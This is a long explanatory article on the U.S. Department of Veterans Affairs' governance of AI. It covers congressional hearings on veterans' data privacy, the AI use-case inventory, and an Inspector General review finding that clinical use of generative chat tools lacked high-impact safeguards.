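In January 2024, Keith Self, a Texas Republican, pressed the VA on what would happen to a vendor that released veterans' data. Worthington deferred to John Oswalt, the VA's chief privacy officer, who said that he had seen the VA cancel contracts and that it would probably refer egregious cases to the Inspector General. Self thought this was far too weak and called for contracts to include severe penalties from the start.

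Self gave the example of Lighthouse, a program that lets outside companies connect to VA data. He said at least one company had apparently made money from veterans' personal information. Worthington was not sure the VA had called this a breach. As he understood it, the department's lawyers had found that some partners were not following the rules, and the VA had removed them. Self replied that a company could misuse the data, keep the benefit and lose only its place in the program. The same objection applies to attestation, because a promise deters misuse only if a company would lose more by breaking it than the data is worth.

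Mariannette Miller-Meeks asked at the same hearing whether the VA trained AI on LAION, a public data set in which private medical photographs had been found. Neither Worthington nor Gil Alterovitz of VHA could say. Worthington said that the VA generally built models and analyzed data in its own environment, and that it tried through its contracts to keep veterans' data out of general-purpose models.

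Matthew Rosendale, then the subcommittee's chairman, asked whether the VA told patients when it used AI to analyze their information. Stephania Griffin, who ran VHA's privacy office, said the VA gave no specific notice because federal privacy rules apply to the use of health information regardless of the technology. Alterovitz added that research studies required informed consent and that VHA was piloting "model cards," short explanations of how a tool uses AI. Rosendale wanted the VA to make disclosure a top priority.

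By September 2025, the VA intended to let patients opt in to the ambient scribe, according to Nikki Budzinski. For less visible uses, such as AI in benefits decisions, Worthington said the department relied on publishing its AI strategy and inventory. Veterans would have to look these up, and would still not learn whether AI had been used in their own case.

### Budzinski's questions about access to data

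Budzinski also named six people and asked Worthington whether he had ever worked with any of them. "Yes, I have come across several of them," he said. When she asked whether they were affiliated with the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the Trump administration's cost-cutting initiative, he answered, "I am not exactly clear on the relationship." He said he believed they were VA employees and that at points they "were introduced as also being part of the DOGE movement."

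She then asked whether any of them had accessed data sets that included patients' medical records or other identifying information. "I am not aware," Worthington said. When she asked whether they had ever asked him or anyone he knew to duplicate data sets, he replied, "No, I was not." Finally, she asked him to commit that no veteran's data had left the department. He answered that, as far as he understood, all VA employees follow "all the VA IT security processes and procedures," and that this "always is a key priority." At the end of the hearing, Budzinski said that the VA had still not replied to a June letter on the subject from Mark Takano, the full committee's senior Democrat.

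## Risk controls and what the Inspector General found

Lawmakers asked Worthington most often about data security, but he also raised other risks. In January 2024 he told the House Committee on Veterans' Affairs that the VA was enthusiastic about AI but "equally concerned about privacy, ethical use and effectiveness." At later hearings he spoke about biased models and the need to keep checking tools after they go live. He linked all of these concerns to veterans' trust, and told the same committee in September 2025 that maintaining that trust would be critical. The concern is partly practical, since a veteran who distrusts a clinic's software may tell the clinician less.

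The VA's older controls are less suited to accuracy than to the other risks. In his June 2024 interview with FedScoop, Worthington argued that software that produces "a best guess" or a piece of content needs new forms of checking. A program that calculates a veteran's monthly payment should give the same answer every time, and a tester can compare it with the published rate. A model that estimates suicide risk can be useful on average but wrong about a particular patient, so testers have to measure its errors over many cases and decide how many they will accept. Chat tools are even harder to test, because two good summaries of a medical record may share few words, and a third may read just as well but leave out an allergy.

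This argument seems to conflict with his later claim that AI has no "second set of rules." He was answering a question about how vendors use veterans' data, and the claim is accurate for security and privacy but wrong as a general description. He explained in his written statement for the same hearing that, in addition to the VA's usual rules, each AI use case goes through an AI impact assessment and a department-level review, which ordinary software does not need. Most of the checks on accuracy and bias are part of these additional requirements.

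### A faster pace under new federal rules

At the February 2024 hearing, Mariannette Miller-Meeks gave an example of a health system adopting AI too quickly. A tool for detecting sepsis, an often fatal condition, had raised alerts for 18 percent of all hospitalized patients but missed 67 percent of sepsis cases. Carolyn Clancy of VHA thought the tool had perhaps "suffered from an excess of enthusiasm." Worthington said the VA wanted to take "a measured approach" so that it fully understood how to monitor such tools before deploying them more broadly.

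By September 2025, Worthington was promising to "aggressively deploy" AI with "strong controls," though he used the word "aggressively" only in his spoken remarks at a hearing that month. In his written statement for the hearing, he promised "strong governance and trust" and set a goal of bringing every high-impact use up to the administration's standards within 12 months.

Between the two hearings, OMB issued its new AI memorandum, M-25-21, which told agencies to remove "unnecessary and bureaucratic requirements that inhibit innovation." The VA Office of Inspector General pointed out that the memorandum also told them to manage AI in proportion to its expected risks. To do both, an agency has to sort its tools correctly by risk, so that it can cut the paperwork for low-risk tools and keep strict checks on the dangerous ones.

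### From principles to safeguards

The VA's controls are based on six principles it adopted in July 2023. As Worthington described them to Congress, an AI tool should have a clear purpose, work safely, protect veterans' data, treat people fairly and be explainable, and someone should monitor it and be accountable for it. Gil Alterovitz told lawmakers in January 2024 that staff used a series of questions to decide whether a proposed use was consistent with the principles. When Matthew Rosendale asked whether anyone had ever rejected a proposed use, Worthington said he would have to check. Without a record of rejections, it is hard to know whether reviewers were stopping bad proposals.

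The VA then records the use in its AI use case inventory. At the same hearing, Keith Self complained that the VA had given the House a list of 128 uses and the Senate a list of 300. Worthington called the inventory "a work in progress" that had grown over time, but he could not explain the difference.

| Inventory | Uses the VA counted | Uses GAO counted | High-impact uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 128, on the list given to the House | 40 | No figure |
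| 2024 | 227 | 229 | 64 percent of GAO's 229, or about 147 |
| 2025 | 367 | No figure | 215, or 59 percent |

Worthington testified in 2025 that the 227 uses were "nearly 100 more" than the year before, which fits the House list of 128. If that list is the right baseline, the inventory grew by about 77 percent in 2024. GAO's figures suggest almost sixfold growth, but its count of 40 for 2023 apparently covered only working tools. For 2024, GAO counted 229 uses and the VA counted 227, and neither has explained the difference. Worthington replied "Yes, approximately" when Morgan Luttrell put the figure of 229 to him.

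GAO found in December 2023 that the VA's AI inventory lacked some required information and had errors in other entries. As of September 2025, the VA had still not carried out GAO's recommendation to fix these problems, according to Harris (2025) in *Key AI Practices Could Help Address Challenges*. Worthington relied on the inventory to inform the public and to track who was checking each tool, so a wrong entry could weaken both.

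The VA then decides whether a use is high-impact. OMB's examples in health care include diagnosis, risk assessment and treatment. For a high-impact use, the VA has to:

- test the tool before deployment;
- assess its likely impact;
- monitor its performance and any harm;
- train the people who use it;
- provide human oversight;
- offer remedies or appeals;
- take account of feedback from users and the public.

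For the ambient scribe, testing could mean comparing its notes with what doctors and patients said. A tool outside the category still needs an authority to operate but does not have to meet these seven requirements.

The VA's 2025 inventory listed 215 uses as high-impact and 152 as not, according to Nextgov's *VA’s AI chatbots not designated high-impact, despite clinical use, watchdog says*. The high-impact share was lower than in GAO's figures for 2024, but OMB had since changed the definition. The VA listed nothing in the inventory's category for uses that an agency presumed to be high-impact and then decided were not.

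AI tools need monitoring after they are deployed, in case they stop working well. Worthington told Nikki Budzinski in September 2025 that the VA recorded an owner for each use, and that colleagues in VHA could ask the owners what they had found. The VA used independent assessors for security reviews, but owners usually want their projects to succeed and may be slow to report that a project is failing. Worthington also said the VA's health system was "particularly well designed" to monitor AI, because it already watched for problems in other kinds of care.

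### Challenges on bias, accuracy and notice

Sheila Cherfilus-McCormick asked about bias at both the January 2024 and September 2025 hearings. At the first, Worthington said the key was to understand the data a model had learned from and its outputs. She pointed out that the VA had struggled to collect data on veterans' race, ethnicity and LGBT+ identity. He said researchers had to be aware of the limits of the VA's data, and that he might need to send her part of the answer later.

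His answer in 2025 was more specific: he said OMB's rules for high-impact AI called for testing a model across demographic groups before deployment and monitoring it afterward. When she asked how the VA was doing this, he said the owners of all the use cases had committed to meeting the standards, but he did not give results from any such test.

Gaps in the data also make the tests harder to run. To find out whether a model misses more illness in Black veterans than in white veterans, a tester needs to know each patient's race, even if the model ignores it, as the second version of REACH VET does. Budzinski asked whether the administration's limits on the data allowed in research data sets and medical files would make the VA's AI less effective. Worthington said he would have to look at the specifics of each case. Mohammad Ghassemi told the subcommittee that bias differs from one data set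 to another, so a vendor's test on another hospital's patients cannot establish whether a model is biased when used on the VA's patients.

Worthington said in 2024 that the VA checked a model's accuracy by comparing its outputs with what it should have produced. When Cherfilus-McCormick asked how often the software that helped process benefits claims made errors, he did not know.

Budzinski raised benefits software again at a hearing in September 2025. She said an automated tool had failed to help staff set the right start dates for payments under the PACT Act, a 2022 law that expanded benefits for veterans exposed to toxic substances, and that this had led to at least $7 billion in improper payments. She cited the VA's Office of Inspector General (OIG), and nobody at the hearing corrected her, but the OIG's *The PACT Act Has Complicated Determining When Veterans’ Benefits Payments Should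 Take Effect* (2025) reports at least $6.8 million, about a thousandth as much.

The Inspector General's estimate came from a sample of 100 of the roughly 131,000 claims that the VA completed in the law's first year. About 24 percent had the wrong start date. The causes included two unreliable software tools, limited guidance, and late training. The executive summary does not describe either tool as AI, but the case is still relevant to monitoring because the law had changed and one of the tools was out of date, yet it was still on an internal page of job aids when the Inspector General recommended removing it.

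In February 2024 Rosendale asked Worthington when the VA would start telling veterans that it was using AI on their information and asking for their consent. Worthington had no date, but said that VHA's ethicists were working on the question and that the VA planned to base its disclosures on the inventory, once it had made the inventory understandable to patients. Rosendale called it "dangerous" and "dishonest" to use AI in the meantime without telling veterans. Worthington replied that much of the AI in use was part of approved medical devices, and that the ethicists would have to work out how far existing disclosure rules already covered it.

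Nineteen months later, he still relied on the inventory for uses that veterans do not encounter directly. Ghassemi proposed a label more like the nutrition label on food, showing veterans which parts of their care came from a model and which from a clinician's judgment. The VA would need to know which parts of a medical record AI had written to produce such a label.

### The Inspector General's review of chat tools

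The Inspector General began reviewing generative AI in VHA in October 2025 and found a problem serious enough to report before finishing. In January 2026, two months before Worthington announced his departure, VA OIG's *Review of VHA’s Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warned that VHA had no formal way to identify, track or resolve the risks of these tools. Worthington's team and VHA's AI institute had not coordinated with the National Center for Patient Safety, which oversees VHA's patient safety programs, when they introduced chat tools for clinical use.

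The full report followed on June 11, 2026. The inspectors read policies, internal messages and meeting minutes, and interviewed leaders in VHA and the VA's technology office. They used Copilot Chat, one of the two tools under review, to help go through the material, and checked its output against the originals. The methods they listed did not include testing the tools' accuracy or comparing AI-drafted notes with patients' records, so their findings cover how the VA managed the tools and do not include an error rate for VA GPT.

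Some of the inspectors' evidence of clinical use came from an app where employees shared prompts, the instructions they give a chat tool. Two VHA employees had created the app on a site that Worthington's team hosted. The VA Office of Inspector General classified 79 of the app's 135 prompts as clinical, including 56 for writing clinical notes and 17 for summarizing. Employees chose which prompts to share, so these counts don't measure how much of the tools' total use was clinical, and the VA had no way to measure it.

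A month before the Inspector General's review began, Worthington described VA GPT's uses as "basic administrative tasks." The Inspector General's findings show that this description was incomplete. The VA was also giving staff instructions for using VA GPT to document patients' care, and VHA had drafted guidance on appropriate clinical use but had not finalized it.

The Inspector General illustrated the risk with a 2025 study of AI-written clinical notes, in which Elham Asgari and colleagues found invented content at a rate of 1.5 percent. They judged 44 percent of the inventions serious enough to affect diagnosis or treatment if left uncorrected, which makes the rate of serious inventions about 0.7 percent. If that is the rate per sentence and the errors are spread evenly, a 30-sentence note has nearly a one in five chance of containing at least one serious invention. The rate for the VA's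 tools could be higher or lower because it depends on the model and the prompt, and the VA did not systematically review its staff's prompts.

### Why the chat tools escaped the stricter rules

The VA classed the ambient scribe as high-impact but not VA GPT or Copilot Chat, although a clinician can use a chat tool for much the same job by pasting in the transcript of a visit and asking for a note. VA AI leaders told the inspectors that using a chat tool was like using a search engine, and emphasized the user's own responsibility. The Inspector General rejected the comparison. A search engine finds existing pages, which the reader can judge by their source, while a chat tool writes new text that can include an invented symptom alongside real ones, with nothing to distinguish them.

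The VA could have made a better argument from OMB's definition, which depends on how an agency uses AI. A tool that mostly drafts emails is not a principal basis for medical decisions. After the January memo, a VA official told Nextgov that clinicians used AI only as a support tool and that staff always made the decisions about care. But clinicians also make the decisions when they use the scribe, which the VA still classed as high-impact. The VA could have listed the clinical use of chat tools as a separate high-impact use and left email drafting under the lighter rules.

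The inspectors linked the decision to the push for speed. One unnamed VA AI leader said the guidance was to "push risk management down to the lowest reasonable level." FedScoop's *VA clinical staff rushed to use generative AI without oversight, watchdog finds* also emphasized the connection with OMB's 2025 memorandum. But that memorandum does not excuse the VA, because it also required safeguards proportionate to the risk.

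### Patient safety reports and the VA's response

The review also tested Worthington's confidence that the health system would notice problems with AI. VHA's system for recording medical errors and near misses receives about 180,000 reports a year. The VA Office of Inspector General searched it for any mention of AI and found none.

This is weak evidence that the tools were safe. The reporting system had no category for AI, and staff may file an incident under what happened to the patient without realizing that a chat tool contributed. If AI leaves a drug out of a summary and a doctor then prescribes something that interacts with it, the report may record only a medication error. The VA also had no way to identify AI-written notes afterward. The patient safety center had asked in 2025 for AI to be added to the system's list of causes, but the Defense Health Agency, which shares the system,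 had not made a formal decision. The Inspector General described no case of a chat tool injuring a patient but did not rule one out.

The report made three recommendations, all to VHA's head, the under secretary for health:

- decide which clinical uses of general-purpose chat tools are allowed, who oversees them and how to reduce the risks;
- evaluate whether the safeguards for high-impact tools such as the scribe should also apply to chat tools in clinical work;
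- add AI risks to existing patient safety programs and train staff to report them.

John Bartrum, the under secretary, agreed with the second and third recommendations and agreed "in principle" with the first. He promised guidance that would require testing before deployment, continued monitoring, training for specific uses and penalties for misuse. A workgroup would write it, led jointly by VHA's AI institute and the chief AI officer's office, which Worthington had left by then.

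The VA had already made some changes after the January memo. It gave the patient safety center a place on a committee that assesses AI, and the center supplied safety information for the launch of new generative AI tools. The center also planned to work with the Defense Health Agency to add an AI category to the reporting system. Bartrum's target for completing all three recommendations was April 2027, 15 months after the Inspector General first warned of the risk.
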